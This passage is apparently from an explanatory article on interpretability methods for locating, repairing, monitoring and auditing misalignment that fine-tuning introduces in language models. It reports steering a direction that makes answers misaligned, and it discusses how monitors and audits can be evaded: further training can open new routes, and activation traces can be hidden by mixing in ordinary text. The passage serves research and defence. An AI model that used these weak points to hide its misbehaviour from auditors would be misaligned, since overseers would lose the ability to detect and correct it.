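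The edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But localization also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer left about 40% of the variation unexplained on average, and localization accounted for at most another 3 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others, so the best place to change a fact isn't necessarily where the model stores it.

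The gap between finding what a misbehavior depends on and finding an edit that removes it is narrower for a fine-tuned model, because a researcher can restore weights to their values in the base model. If restoring some weights ends the misbehavior, the researcher has learned that it depends on those weights and has also found an edit that works. An edit elsewhere in the model may still work better.

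### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Even a successful patch can mislead if it swaps a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Of its three hidden units, units 1 and 3 equal x and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so only unit 3 matters in normal use. The table shows what happens when the network runs on the input 1 with values patched in from a run on the input 5.

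| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row gives exactly the output expected if that direction carried the input. But unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2, which can affect the output, never varies without the patch. The difference between the two runs along that direction comes entirely from unit 1, and the patch moves half of it into unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

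They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where a direction in an MLP layer appeared to encode the order of two names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Hase and colleagues used, which could explain why those edits work at layers that don't store the fact. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

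Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as simply facts about how networks represent information. They also object to the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that the next matrix maps to zero and checks whether the remainder still works. Unit 3 is the right answer in the tiny network, but it fails this test because the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

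The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order in this network. If one first rescales each remainder to length 1, both directions give 5 and the test accepts both.

Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP directions changed the model's answer as predicted at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets about 92% of these questions right.

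A simpler check is to transplant the whole component that contains the direction. Replacing units 1 and 2 leaves the output at 1, which suggests that the direction inside them does nothing in normal use. Two real effects that cancel would give the same result, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. The dispute matters for claims about what fine-tuning changed, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the model, because patching the direction changes the output either way.

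### Many circuits for one behavior

A behavior may also have more than one correct location. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 did the task perfectly. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret each of these circuits as a series of logical steps. Larger networks had many more, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

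Language models show something similar, though they are very different from this network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for the task about Mary, John and the drink, penalizing overlap with circuits already found. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Even with all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time.

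Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Each circuit was therefore sufficient and necessary. If f is monotone, two such circuits must share at least one connection, so the 96 shared connections may matter more than their small number suggests. But no single connection seems essential. The researchers also found a circuit of only three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, they still found other good circuits. The search trains its selection of connections to perform the task, so it may partly create these circuits, much as training found effective edits at random heads.

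Searches that don't penalize overlap give less extreme results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed even between repeated searches, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can also change substantially when researchers substitute equivalent examples.

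These results show that a published list of components is usually one of several that would work. Location is still meaningful, because for a given fine-tune, base model and scoring rule, each hybrid either misbehaves or doesn't. The full collection of minimal removal sets is therefore well defined, even if nobody can compute it. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and the same approach would suit removal sets.

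Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough for predicting or controlling a model without being the only valid one.

### Two claims rewritten

Take the sentence "misalignment lives in these heads", and suppose that the evidence is the five-head restoration in the finance fine-tune. "Lives in" suggests that the heads store the misalignment and could produce it alone, and a restoration supports neither. A better version would be:

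In this fine-tune, replacing the outputs of five attention heads with their base-model outputs lowered the share of misaligned answers to nine prompts from 51% to 12.5%, while doing the same for random heads did not lower it. It is unknown whether these heads can produce misaligned answers in the base model.

If there is only room for a few words, "most of this fine-tune's misaligned answers depended on these heads" is accurate for those prompts.

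The sentence "this direction causes misalignment" is ambiguous. It could mean that the direction *can* make a model misbehave, or that it *did* make this fine-tune misbehave. Steering supports only the former, as the Gemma 3 feature for justifying lethal force illustrates. For the persona direction that Nadaf studied, the evidence supports this version:

Adding this direction to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at 0.3 times the length of a typical activation, made about 45% of answers misaligned, while random directions produced no misaligned answers. Blocking the subspace that contains it removed about 36% of the misalignment in one fine-tune. It is unknown whether fine-tuning moves the model this far along the direction.

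### Repair, monitoring and auditing

If the goal is repair, a successful restoration is enough, regardless of what it shows about where the misbehavior is stored. Restoring weights produces an ordinary model that takes no more compute to run. Restoring activations requires running the base model alongside the fine-tuned model for every token. The simplest repair is to go back to the base model, so a partial restoration is worthwhile only if it keeps a useful skill that the model learned in fine-tuning. The researcher should measure that skill too.

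A successful transplant is more useful to someone who wants to copy a skill from a fine-tuned model into another model, because it shows which components install the misbehavior by themselves and should be left out.

Monitoring requires a component that the misbehavior depends on. If restoring the base model's outputs at S reliably ends the misbehavior, then S's outputs must have differed from the base model's whenever the fine-tuned model misbehaved, since replacing them with identical outputs would have changed nothing. A monitor that compares the two can therefore detect a difference, though the outputs may differ just as much during harmless answers. Such a difference isn't guaranteed for an installing set, because a fine-tuned model with a substitute for that set can misbehave while the set's outputs match the base model's. Further training can also create new routes around S, so the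 restoration test has to be repeated after each update.

Auditing a fine-tune with unknown training data is harder, because neither test can begin until someone knows which misbehavior to score. Comparing the activations of the base and fine-tuned models can provide a first guess. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that runs both models on unrelated web text and averages the difference between their residual streams over the first five tokens. For a fine-tune on risky financial advice, this difference translated into words that included "stocks" and "investments".

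An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of 33 fine-tunes as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, the traces may be overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, so their absence doesn't show that a fine-tune is harmless.

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can write prompts that bring it out, then restore large blocks of layers to see which blocks the behavior depends on. If restoring a block leaves the scores unchanged, that result applies only to the behaviors the auditor scored.
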